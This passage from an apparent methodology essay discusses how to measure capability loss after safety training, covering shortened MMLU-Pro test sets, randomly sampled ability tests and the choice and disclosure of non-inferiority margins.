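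A team can also shorten the test. Kübler and colleagues had a model answer the MMLU-Pro questions ten times with some randomness and dropped those it always got right or always got wrong. This almost halved the test but kept 86% to 89% of the flips caused by two kinds of compression. It is riskier for safety training, because it drops the questions the baseline always got right, and a new error on one of those is strong evidence of real damage. It is usually better to run fewer questions without filtering them this way and make a weaker claim. With 200 questions per test and a 15% flip rate, a team can usually rule out a loss of about 7 points on each test.

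A test suite also can't cover everything a model can do. Naming the tests in the claim keeps it honest, but doesn't help someone who needs an untested skill. The developer might do better by listing many abilities and choosing some to test at random after training is finished, so that the method can't be tuned to the tests. If 20 randomly chosen abilities all stayed within their margins, and each test were reliable, the developer could say with 95% confidence that no more than about 14% of the listed abilities had declined by more than their margins. Abilities that nobody thought to list would still be left out.

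The objection that margins are arbitrary is partly right. Yuan acknowledges that the 5-point margin was a personal judgment, and no formula can determine how much mathematical ability is worth giving up for safety. But a developer who says "marginal loss" makes the same judgment without disclosing it. *Safety Under Scaffolding* repeats its analysis with margins of 1, 3 and 5 points, and *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the smallest margin its data support. In the worked example, the smallest supported margin would be 1.2 points for general knowledge. A reader who thinks 2 points is too lenient could then see that the result also satisfies a margin of 1.5, but not 1.
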